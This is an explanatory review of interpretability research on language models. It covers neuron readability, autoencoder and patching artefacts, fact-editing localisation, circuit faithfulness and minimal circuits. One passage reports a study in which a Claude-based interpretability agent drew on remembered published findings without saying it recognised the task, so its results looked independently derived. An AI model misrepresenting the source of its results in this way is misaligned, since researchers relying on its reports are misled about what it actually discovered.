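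One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both texts, it makes the model more likely to predict "John". Yet by the standards of 2023 the neuron is polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't include that name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. "At once" makes this a fairly easy test to pass. Neurons in Llama and Qwen models multiply two numbers, where GPT-2's neurons pass one number through a curve:

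activation = SiLU(x · g) × (x · u)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two vectors of input weights, and SiLU is a function that pushes negative values towards zero. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can add or subtract its output vector. If adding it favours one concept and subtracting it favours an unrelated one, the same neuron can favour either concept, but never both at once.

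In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata counts each neuron's two signs separately and calls each one a pole. The essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to his associates and "MAGA" hats. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as offshoots of the main job, and thinks most apparent polysemanticity develops this way during training. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself"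 unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with how one counts such cases, and offers it as a rough guide.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to make the idea more precise. They defined a neuron's role by the neurons that activate it and the later neurons that use its output. They grouped the times a neuron was active by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

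Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Its feed-forward blocks consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of what these neurons contribute therefore comes from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

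AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. Random text contains few near misses, so this test has the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In another harder test, the descriptions made it possible to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

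### Better tools or cleaner networks?

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Model | Neuron design | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | one number through a curve | Does a description of the input predict the activation? |
| Bricken and colleagues | a one-layer model | one number through a curve | Can a rater form a hypothesis about the neuron? |
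| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | two numbers multiplied | Does each pole have one main job? |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | two numbers multiplied, with experts | Does one role cause most of the effect? |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | two numbers multiplied | Does the neuron add unrelated concepts at once? |

The difference between 1.7% and 90% arises because the new methods reveal what the old ones missed, because newer models have neurons that are easier to read, or both. The two figures therefore don't establish that most of GPT-2 XL's neurons were readable and that the first study missed nearly all of them.

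There is some evidence that neurons seem more readable now partly because methods have improved, and not only because the networks are newer. If newer networks were the whole explanation, asking what activates a neuron should give clearer answers in them, but researchers who still mainly ask this continue to find mixtures. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity widespread and gets better descriptions by dividing each neuron's activations into several groups by meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept respond to others, though each concept tends to produce activations of a different strength.

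Cammarata's work on images suggests that the network's design matters too. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata then made architectural changes that later networks use, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers still had messy neurons, although the ones he followed had spread into related subjects rather than arbitrary ones. GPT-2 also has an old design, so its neurons may be messier than Qwen's. But GPT-2 is a different kind of network from InceptionV1, so these results don't show how much messier.

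Smaller models also generally need a larger share of their neurons at each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share that 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Gemma 3 needed 37.9% at 270 million weights and 21.5% at 27 billion. If GPT-2 follows this trend, its smallest version would need more than a third of its neurons at each token. But the number of neurons needed rises with size, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in Gemma 3, so a larger model's computation isn't simpler to follow overall.

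The result from Tigges and colleagues also depends partly on the mixture-of-experts design. One expert in each layer processes every token, and they left its neurons untouched. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the model needed at least 12% of its active neurons to meet the same limit, up from 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router, which GPT-2 lacks, had already sorted the tokens.

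### Reading GPT-2's neurons again

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the 2026 methods on GPT-2. The closest is Balogh's study of the last feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, which assigned individual roles to almost none of that block's neurons. Balogh also looked for a similar scheme in the other eleven layers by searching for neurons that are active together. In the last layer, the most closely matched pair were both active on 99.8% of the tokens that activated either, while no pair in any other layer exceeded 38.4%. This search doesn't show whether the remaining neurons would have one main role if researchers traced their inputs and effects.

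Other studies have found readable neurons in GPT-2 small without examining every one. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The researchers found it mainly by analysing the weights, using one sample text to set the scale of the attention heads. GPT-2's neurons for comparing years are a less clear example, because each neuron's function can be described but they produce a usable cutoff only together.

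Using a better model to write descriptions of neurons won't be enough on its own to settle whether they are readable. On the website Neuronpedia, GPT-4-turbo describes the first neuron in GPT-2 small's first layer as responding to names of people or places, while GPT-5 describes it as responding to a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. The site lists no score for either description.

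Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to describing individual neurons. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million autoencoder features for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. At the same rate, describing all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would cost about $32, and describing those in GPT-2 XL about $270. Tracing each neuron's connections, as Tigges and colleagues did, would cost more.

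A fair comparison would apply both the 2023 and the 2026 methods to GPT-2 XL and to a recent model. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a related job, and ideally have raters judge texts without knowing whether they came from one neuron or two. They would probably have to read the output vectors with the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens has worked poorly on GPT-2 so far. Counting positive and negative activations separately would make little difference for GPT-2, because its neurons' activations can't fall below about −0.17.

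If the new methods gave GPT-2 XL a score close to 90%, that would mean its neurons were readable in 2019 and the early tools failed to show it. A score still near 2% would mean that newer networks have more readable neurons. If the score fell in between, researchers would need the old method's results on the recent model to separate the effect of better tools from that of more readable networks. inneratom-ai has announced a study that will test Cammarata's 90% estimate, but has not said whether it will include GPT-2.

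### The case for superposition and learned features

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the information there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

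That removes an important example of superposition, but other evidence for it remains. Anthropic's researchers had shown in small artificial networks that training can produce overlapping features when each feature is rare. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* still reported in July 2026 that many neurons correspond to no human concept.

Even if each neuron were readable, superposition could also affect the connections between neurons, as Turner, Wu and Batson explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). In GPT-2 small, for example, all 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream with only 768 coordinates, so their output vectors have to overlap. An early neuron may therefore appear to have a strong connection to a later one even if no text ever activates both. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features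 that were never active together across millions of tokens. A complete list of what GPT-2's neurons do would not show which of their connections matter.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has much more to compress, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that overlapping features in both places would create too much noise. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons and Turner and colleagues about connections.

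There is also evidence for learned features: *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that several studies have found autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that autoencoders reproduce a model imperfectly and sometimes split one concept among several features. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) offers a compromise, building features from small groups of neurons that are active together. In tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, these groups were better than autoencoder features at steering the model's output. The most useful unit in GPT-2 may therefore be larger than one neuron, even if many single neurons are readable.

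A neuron's apparent role also depends on the texts researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire studies, points out that interpretability is partly meant to explain behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron might have one role on ordinary text and another on the unusual prompts that cause such behaviour.

Practical tests have given mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text in open models. This generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

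## How can a reported discovery turn out to be an artefact?

Researchers test whether a pattern comes from the model or from the tool by applying the tool where the pattern should disappear, such as in a network with random weights, or by checking whether the pattern also appears with other texts. These tests have cast doubt on some findings in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J and strengthened others.

### A BERT coordinate with several meanings

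In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector. They called these coordinates neurons, although they are not the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. For each coordinate, they looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that gave it the highest value.

The top sentences for coordinate 221 differed between collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, they asked what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have formed a neat but misleading account of the coordinate.

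Two annotators then judged each of 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen:

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| highest values on one coordinate | 20 of 25 |
| highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| at random | 4 of 29 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as BERT's own coordinates did, so a pattern is not evidence that a coordinate has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction often come from one cluster. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences come from a different cluster in each collection.

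BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but looking at the ten sentences that score highest on a direction is a poor way to find them. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. For 1.9% of word-coordinate pairs, the count rose or fell steadily in all four collections of sentences they used. By chance, a steady trend would appear in a given collection 1.7% of the time and almost never in all four.

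### Features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can fail in a similar way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, so its features should be much harder to describe.

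Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and used it to predict, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the smallest Pythia models, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained versions, but the gap narrowed with size, and in the largest model the scores were about the same. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well.

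A random network can produce readable features because it gives each token its own vector, and later layers pass on a scrambled version of that vector. In an untrained model, for example, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its description correctly mentioned written documents. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred, the features' interpretability scores fell to near chance.

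The trained and random models did differ in how many kinds of token activated a feature. To measure this, the researchers used entropy:

entropy = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose through the layers in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that covered many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Such a feature is therefore better evidence that the model learned something than a feature for a single word.

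Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept each feature's direction close to a random starting direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Descriptions of these features were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder. Edits to the model's factual answers worked about equally well with either autoencoder.

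This baseline is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream are almost at right angles, so a turn of 37° towards something in the data can reflect a lot of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that the autoencoder explained fell from 85% to 58%, and the score for edits fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. Learned directions therefore helped on both measures, but they made no difference when the task was to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single best feature. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

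Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that make them up.

### Directions that the model doesn't use

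A probe can detect information that cannot reach the model's output. In each of GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks, a matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations have no effect on later computation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a direction of this kind on the name task. Activations along it clearly separated sentences that mention the right name first from sentences that mention it second. A probe could have used this direction to read the order of the names, but patching it had no effect.

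Activation patching should rule out such false leads, but it can produce its own when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second value + third value

The output ignores the first value, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activation for 5 along the direction halfway between the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if that direction carried the input. But the patch got this result by taking the difference between the two inputs from the first value and adding half of it to the second, which the network never normally uses.

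The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched for a direction representing the order of the names in layer 8's feed-forward block, which contributes very little to the known circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

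| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole block slightly helped the right name, so the block doesn't normally carry this signal. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. (The residual stream has no fully disconnected part, so there they used the part that the name movers' queries cannot read.)

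Some of the search method's developers responded two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the feed-forward direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. The percentages in the table can also mislead, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often share a signal and could change the answer together.

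Wu and colleagues also say that removing the disconnected part is an unfair test, because even the third value in the tiny network fails it. They calculate that the patch then moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 because they leave the remaining vector shorter than length one, the length that the formula for patching a direction assumes. At that length, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because what remains of it points the same way. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test separates real directions from illusory ones.

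Patching the whole component avoids this problem. It could still miss a signal if two directions in the component normally cancelled each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every feed-forward block where such directions can be found.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network can pass every causal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

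Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, several ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons also fitted perfectly. The researchers then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found both algorithms, each in more than one place, and changing the neurons had exactly the effect expected from the algorithm.

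XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have little evidence for rejecting a wrong explanation. They can test a language model on far more prompts, but it also has vastly more possible circuits. Wang and colleagues' two circuits for the name task were not separated by faithfulness, a score that depends on the method of ablation, but were separated by their completeness test. More generally, researchers can look for inputs or interventions on which rival circuits make different predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control the model. A claim that the model works in one particular way does require a unique explanation.

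### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts. They also developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one weight matrix in one of these blocks. ROME's success seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those blocks.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer helped restore the right answer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers, and measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in that answer's probability:

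score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In GPT-J, tracing results did little to predict where edits would succeed. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the standard choice for editing GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method usually edit.

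ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They found a relationship between tracing results and editing success only when they made the editing task closely resemble causal tracing, and even then the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

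Dormant directions can explain why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never held the original fact.

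### AI agents and published circuits

Unlike older tools, AI agents may repeat a paper's findings from memory instead of reproducing them, because their training text may include the paper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. The agent designed and ran experiments to work out what each component does. Another model, GPT-5, compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones, and they matched fairly well.

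The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number and described their roles correctly. It made some mistakes elsewhere, such as wrongly listing heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads.

This was easy to miss in the agent's work. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper's, and some were wrong. To see whether it was relying on the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

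result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α but dropped sharply above 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise could be due to memory or to real patterns that were still visible.

Published answers can also be wrong, so an agent that disagrees with a paper may be right. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

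Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, which should be very little if the heads do the same job. They then score how well a grouping fits these measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the name circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The check tests only whether an agent has grouped the right heads together. Researchers would do better to test the agent's descriptions on circuits that nobody has written about.

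### Applying the tests to two older findings

The signal that carries the position of the repeated name's first appearance to GPT-2 small's name movers passes most of these tests. Makelov and colleagues tested their residual-stream direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so it is not tied to the sentences used to find it. The effect remained when they removed the part of the direction that the name movers' queries cannot read, and patching the whole residual stream at that point had a similar effect.

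They also calculated a direction from the name movers' attention scores alone, without searching for one that changed the answer. Its cosine similarity with the first direction was 0.78, where two random directions would be close to 0. Patching this second direction also put the wrong name ahead on average.

Wu and colleagues, who dispute much of the original paper, reproduced this result. Their patch changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the feed-forward block. They are less certain what each attention head contributes. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most in layer 8, as expected from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but patching a direction in those two heads together changed the answer less than 20% of the time.

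The claim that particular middle feed-forward blocks store facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J remains in doubt. Causal tracing gives it some support, but successful edits no longer count as confirmation. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in single blocks that could make the model place one landmark in another's city, although patching the whole block had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may represent only an instruction to give the other answer.

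A whole block may have a weak effect and still hold part of the fact, since several neighbouring blocks may share it. Researchers could test this by patching groups of blocks together, using facts and wordings that weren't used to choose the group. Geva and colleagues have stronger evidence for their finding that information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt, because they cut off that route directly.

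## How much of a model's behaviour do the known mechanisms explain?

The circuit for predicting names reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's score on that one task. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually measure instead how much of a model's general ability to predict text remains when they replace part of the model with a reconstruction. Neither figure measures the share of everything the model does that researchers can explain. That share is the hardest of the three to measure and probably by far the smallest.

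### How stable is a faithfulness score?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders remeasured the name circuit's faithfulness after changing details of the test. In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences. They let the heads in the circuit act only at the token positions given in the circuit's description.

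| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| replace single connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | much higher |
| replace outputs with those from another sentence instead of an average | lower |
| ignore the token positions in the circuit's description | lower |
| average over more three-name sentences | higher |
| use sentences in which the repeated name comes first | higher |
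| calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

The first change matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so testing connections at the right token positions matches their hypothesis best. Yet the median score on that test is well above 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that testing whole components can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components can use connections outside the circuit. For the name circuit, however, the stricter test gave the higher score, so researchers can't correct the looser test's scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

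Averaging the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's can give a different faithfulness score from dividing first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so faithfulness is 100% by Wang and colleagues' method. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

A few sentences gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model gives the right name only a slight lead over the wrong one. If that lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. Scores for more typical sentences also varied widely, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which fits the later finding that it reproduces few of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

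*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a correct connection to an incomplete circuit can move its output on one sentence further from the model's, even though the circuit becomes a better description overall. An occasional mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily count against a circuit, but it is harder to discount wide variation in how closely a finished circuit matches the model across the sentences it is meant to explain.

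Some of the variation arises because the circuit's task depends on the type of ablation. When researchers replace activations outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names. If they use zeros instead, it also has to predict that a name comes next.

Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how researchers remove it. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's value with the one from another text therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the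 correct circuit, and their three search methods, which swap values between texts, had failed to recover that circuit. Miller and colleagues stopped counting this connection as part of the circuit and made all three methods test individual connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that an automated search had found in GPT-2 on one version of the name task and scored them on others, where 1 is a perfect match. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on a version with three people. Because the circuit scored poorly even on its own sentences, these results reflect a weak search as well as the change of prompts.

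Even a stable score would leave open how much the intact model depends on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", which compares the damage from removing only the circuit with the damage from removing everything:

kill = (full model − model without the circuit) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 3, the model without the circuit 2, and the fully ablated model −1, then removing the circuit loses 1 of the 4 points between the full and ablated models. Kill is therefore 25%, even if the circuit alone scores nearly 3. The rest of the model can do most of the task without the circuit, as the backup name movers do when the main ones are missing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a related case in which two circuits share few connections but are equally faithful. If each scores 90%, neither is the only part of the model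 that can do 90% of the task.

### The smallest circuit that is enough

The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a high faithfulness score is informative only if the circuit is small. Researchers define a "minimal" circuit in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, but such a circuit can still contain unnecessary components. Suppose one component carries the answer, another adds 5 to it and a third subtracts 5. Removing either of the last two spoils the result, but removing both leaves a working circuit with one component. The strictest definition requires the smallest possible working circuit.

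In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, published in November 2026, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues found the smallest set of attention heads for the name task by their own definition. They take two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that John gives the drink in one and Mary in the other. They run the model on one prompt, but at the final token they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs from the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the other prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

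μ(S) = share of prompt pairs for which swapping the heads in S succeeds

circuit size = number of heads in the smallest S with μ(S) > τ

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and at τ = 0.9 GPT-2 small's circuit size is three. The three heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are all S-inhibition heads, and swapping them together succeeded on 90.5% of 2,048 prompt pairs. Swapping a single head succeeded on at most 7.3% of the prompt pairs, and swapping two heads succeeded on at most 46.6%, across all 10,296 possible combinations.

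This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, because the two methods test different things. Theirs tests whether the 26 heads can do the task when averages replace the outputs of all the others. In a swap, the rest of the model runs normally. The new outputs of the S-inhibition heads already contain the work of earlier heads, and the name movers respond to them as usual. Changing three heads is therefore enough to change the answer, even though those three could not produce it by themselves.

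He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which Stanford researchers had trained with a single recipe and different random seeds. Each had a circuit size of two, and in each model exactly one pair of heads was enough. All six models preferred the right name at least 98.9% of the time, so the difference between OpenAI's model and the other five doesn't show up in their accuracy. That difference could come from the training recipes, but the researchers also tested ten versions of Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed, and the smallest sets they found ranged from one head to five. Retraining GPT-2 small with the same recipe might therefore produce a different circuit from the one in OpenAI's model.

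The threshold matters too. GPT-2 small's three heads pass 0.9 by only half a percentage point, and at 0.95 the smallest set the researchers found has four. This also affects how much evidence a claim needs. The paper derives a lower limit on the average number of swaps needed to establish that some set of a given size is enough. If the best set's success rate is only slightly above the threshold, the limit is roughly:

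number of swaps ≈ ln(1/α) × 2τ(1 − τ) / Δ²

Here α is the accepted chance of asserting a false claim, and Δ is the gap between the best set's success rate and τ. With α = 0.05, τ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.005, the limit is about 21,600 swaps. Halving the gap quadruples the limit. The researchers' own test needed a median of 93,916 swaps to establish the three-head claim for GPT-2 small. In one of the five other models, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and a two-head claim needed only 391 swaps.

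Researchers usually test far fewer prompts and accept whatever the estimate shows. In the six models, claims that were false by half a percentage point were accepted this way 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

Choosing between names may also need unusually few heads. When the task was to continue a repeated pair of random words, the search found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve heads in any of the ten Pythia models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Running 79 heads alone kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer. Running 189 heads produced a stronger preference than the whole model, 0.89 compared with 0.55 when the answers were symbols. The paper describes populations of heads rather than a minimal set.

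### Loss recovered and the remaining error

The standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure the loss again. They then compare the result with the loss when they remove that layer's activations altogether:

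loss recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with layer removed − model's own loss)

Suppose that a model's loss is 3.3, rises to 3.5 with reconstructed activations, and is 10.3 with the layer removed:

(10.3 − 3.5) / (10.3 − 3.3) = 6.8 / 7.0 = 97%

A rise of 0.2 in the loss is large for a language model, even if the explanation looks almost complete. A rise that size means the probability of the right token is typically about 18% lower. In a small model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a rise of 0.23 returned the loss to its level after 11.8% of training.

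In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report the same problem in GPT-4. An autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss at one layer, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison by computing power because the recovery score is measured against removing the layer, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

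Figures for GPT-2 small in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) show how far this can go. The model's loss on web text was 3.12, but it rose to 132.27 when the researchers set the output of the first feed-forward block to zero. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.82. By the formula, it would recover:

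(132.27 − 10.82) / (132.27 − 3.12) = 94%

It would get this score without having learned anything about language.

Comparing with an average activation is more demanding than comparing with zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports both for autoencoders of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

| Features | Loss recovered, compared with zero | Loss recovered, compared with the average | Squared error |
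|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 97.8% | 96.7% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 1.14 |

The largest autoencoder has 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its squared error is only 58% lower. The last doubling reduced the error by 6%.

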